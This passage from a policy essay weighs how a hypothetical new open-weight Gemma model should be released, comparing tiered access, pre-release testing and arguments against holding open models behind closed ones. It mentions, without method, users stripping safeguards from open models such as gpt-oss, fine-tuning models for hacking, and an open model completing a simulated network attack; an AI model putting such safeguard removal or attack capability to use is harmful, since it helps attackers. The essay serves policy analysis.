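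The plan doesn't make clear whether Google would have to share Gemma with the body. Google would be a "Frontier Lab" because of Gemini, and Hassabis writes that such companies would share "models", which could include Gemma. But he also writes that non-frontier models would be exempt, and gives startups and universities as examples. The body could remove the doubt by testing every model whose weights a Frontier Lab plans to publish. Google has published four main generations of Gemma since February 2024, so this wouldn't be much extra work.

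Hassabis also wants companies to work with the body on serious weaknesses that people find after release. Google could do little about such weaknesses in copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded, so open models would need a stricter test before release.

### Release in tiers

An absolute rule would set the conditions of access to the new Gemma according to what the model can do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes such a rule. Developers would open a model only as far as they could show was safe. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on tests and danger thresholds, and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help design the tests.

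Most models could remain free to download. If a model above a threshold was still valuable to science, the developer could offer the weights only to approved researchers, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with health records. The developer could also let researchers experiment with a model in a "sandbox", a controlled computer environment, without giving them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open access.

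Özcan and colleagues argue that common thresholds are needed because companies now make release decisions by their own standards. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on a combined set of general benchmarks. Those scores don't show that DeepSeek's model was equally useful for weapons, but no one was required to show that it wasn't.

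Whether Google could release the new Gemma openly would depend on the limit the institutes set. If they set it at Google's critical level, Google could publish the weights as long as the model stayed below that level even after experts had removed its refusals and fine-tuned it for hacking. If they wanted a safety margin for open models and set the limit at the alert threshold, Google might have to restrict the weights to approved users. The older Gemini's results would be a reason to test Gemma carefully, but they wouldn't be enough to decide its release, because the two models may differ in hacking ability.

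*Beyond the Binary* doesn't give numerical thresholds, so Google couldn't yet apply its proposal as a rule. The open rival doesn't affect whether Gemma has crossed a threshold, but it does affect what restricting Gemma would achieve. If the rival were equally good at hacking, keeping Gemma from the public would mainly affect people who can't use a server. This is why Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes in different countries to agree on standards.

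OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss for malicious tasks before releasing it and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in their later essay *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, accept that this may seem sensible but call it "a moving target", and object that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. They count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss whose safeguards users have removed.

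Their own rule isn't completely fixed either, since they would judge whether a model was safe "under current conditions". If hospitals repaired their software, institutes could reasonably allow the release of a model they would have restricted a year earlier. That is different from allowing it because a competitor had published something equally dangerous, since better security makes an attack less likely to work and a competitor's release gives attackers another tool.

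Under restricted downloads, an approved researcher can still copy and share the weights. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted it online within about a week. A sandbox would be safer for a model close to the danger threshold, though less convenient for research that needs full control of the weights.

### The case against holding open models back

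Ben Brooks makes the opposite argument in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). According to his AI Frontiers profile, he is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and previously led public policy at Stability AI, which released the image model Stable Diffusion. He observes that OpenAI and Meta were moving towards the arrangement Google already had, with closed models at the frontier and open models behind it. He thinks powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce with a less burdensome measure.

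His first reason is that the evidence of catastrophic risk is weak. Experts disagreed about how much AI would help attackers, and in August 2025 Brooks judged that even the best models gave them only "negligible advantages". A model's dangerous answer is also only one step towards harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair software and DNA suppliers can refuse orders, so society doesn't have to rely entirely on safeguards inside the model.

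His second reason is that a permanent gap would concentrate power. If businesses and public agencies need the best AI to do their work, and only a few companies offer it, they must accept those companies' prices and rules. A hospital can inspect an open model, adapt it to local needs and keep patients' records on its own computers. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) makes a similar argument about research, warning against a future in which scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories.

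Brooks would probably release the hypothetical Gemma, and the trailing test would also allow it. He would disagree with the test if that Gemma matched Google's newest Gemini, because he doesn't think a model should have to trail another to be released.

The concentration argument gets stronger as AI improves faster. When abilities change slowly, a year-old model is a decent substitute for the newest one. At the 3.6-month doubling rate, it falls far short, and a business that relies on it may struggle to compete. Still, open models that arrive late leave people with far more independence than no open models would. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a gap of a year or two so that the world can prepare, although it treats open models going rogue as a smaller concern than AI systems seizing power from within influential institutions.

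Brooks's point about evidence has held up less well. In 2026, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network by itself, so the advantage open models can give an attacker is no longer clearly negligible. Özcan and colleagues had also answered the general argument a month before Brooks published it, writing that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong, because years of widespread use without a disaster are some evidence that the models people have been using are safe, though much weaker evidence about a new model with abilities that earlier ones lacked.

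The best reply to Brooks is that Google can't take the weights back if it publishes the new Gemma and the model turns out to be dangerous. Brooks acknowledges that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model. If Google waits and the model turns out to be safe, it can still publish later, and people lose some months of use. Even a small, uncertain risk may therefore justify a short delay.

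Some invented numbers show how short. Suppose each month without the new Gemma costs the public $50 million in lost benefits, and that a dangerous Gemma would lead to $20 billion of damage. If waiting would prevent the damage, it is worthwhile when

chance of danger × $20 billion > $50 million × months of waiting

A one-month delay is worth it if the chance is above 0.25%, or 1 in 400, and a 12-month delay is worth it if the chance is above 3%. Testing can fit into a month, since Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. A 12-month delay is harder to justify for a model that nobody has tested, and it prevents the damage only if defenders use the year well.

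This reply is a stronger argument for testing than for keeping open models permanently behind closed ones. Brooks accepts much of it. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and record why they decided to publish. He and the supporters of tiered release could therefore agree on the same hacking tests for the new Gemma.

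Brooks and the tiered approach would lead to different decisions if the results were unclear. Suppose the new Gemma, with its refusals removed, completed half of a simulated attack, and experts couldn't agree whether more fine-tuning would let it finish. Brooks would probably have Google publish the weights, because nobody had shown an unacceptable risk. Under the tiered approach, Google would have to restrict them until it could show that wider release was safe.
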